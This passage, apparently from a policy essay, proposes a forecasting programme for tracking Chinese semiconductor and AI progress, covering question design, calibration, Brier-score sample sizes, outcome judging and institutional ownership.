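A programme could start with 60 questions a year. Some would have answers within months, such as how many lithography machines China will import next quarter. Others would break a slow development into steps. For EUV lithography, analysts could forecast when a Chinese light source will reach 100 watts, when a Chinese company will make usable masks and when a machine will expose its first working chip.

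To test forecasting accuracy, three groups and an AI system would answer the same questions on the same day. The groups would be agency analysts with access to secret intelligence, engineers with security clearances, and outsiders using public information. Comparing the analysts' accuracy with the outsiders' would help show when secret intelligence improves a forecast. Because the groups would also differ in skill, the agencies would have to record which secret reports the analysts used.

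Analysts should answer some questions with a range. For example, they could give a range that they think has an 80 per cent chance of containing Huawei's annual output of AI processors. If they are well calibrated, about eight in ten of their ranges will contain the true figure. Question writers would have to specify whether processors with TSMC dies count, since it was unclear whether Jeffrey Kessler's estimate of 200,000 included them.

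People who made none of the forecasts should judge which ones came true, using teardowns, government tests of AI models and company accounts. They may have to leave questions about secret facts open for years, until a defector or a published document settles them.

Results would come slowly. Suppose one group's Brier score is truly 0.03 better than another's, and the difference between them on a single question typically varies by 0.2. The measured gap would be twice its standard error only after about

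$$\left(\frac{2 \times 0.2}{0.03}\right)^2 \approx 178$$

questions, or three years' worth. It would take longer if many questions depended on the same event, such as a new export ban.

The programme should measure warning separately from forecasting accuracy. Every quarter, a few outside engineers could list the ten most important developments in Chinese chips and AI and check how many the forecasting questions had covered. If they had covered only four, the team would need better questions, even if its forecasts were accurate. Engineers, case officers and AI systems could suggest new ones.

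Forecasters' names should probably stay private at first, because anonymity made ACE's participants more willing to risk being wrong. Later, good scores could help the careers of specialists who now get little credit for slow work.

The secret prediction market lacked a permanent owner and customers who used its forecasts. A new programme would need an office with its own budget, and the export-control bureau should choose some of the questions. For each question, officials could write down in advance what they would do if the forecast probability were 20 per cent and if it were 70 per cent, because they don't need a forecast that wouldn't change their decision.

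The forecasting itself would take little time. ACE's participants each needed about an hour a week, so 40 people would together spend about as many hours on it as one full-time analyst works.
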